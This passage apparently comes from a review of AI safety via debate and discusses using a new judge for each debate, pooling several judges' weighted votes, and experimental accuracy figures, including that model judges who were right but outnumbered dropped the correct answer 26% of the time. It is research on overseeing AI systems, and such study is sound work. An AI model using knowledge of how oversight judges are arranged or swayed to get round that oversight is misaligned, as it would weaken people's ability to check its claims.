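Using a new judge for each debate would prevent any effect from accumulating across debates. For a model judge, this only requires starting a new session. A company that relies on a small pool of trained people can't replace them after every case, but it could avoid sending them the same disputed claim twice, as Khan and colleagues did with their stories. No experiment has compared new judges with returning ones, so the benefit is unknown, and experienced judges may have skills that newcomers lack.

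Combining the votes of several new judges can also improve accuracy. In the science-fiction experiment, pooling up to six people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues found a similar benefit for people, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after a weighted vote, but letting the judges discuss the case afterwards added nothing. Among three copies of the same model, discussion harmed judges who were right but outnumbered. They abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 18% of the time.
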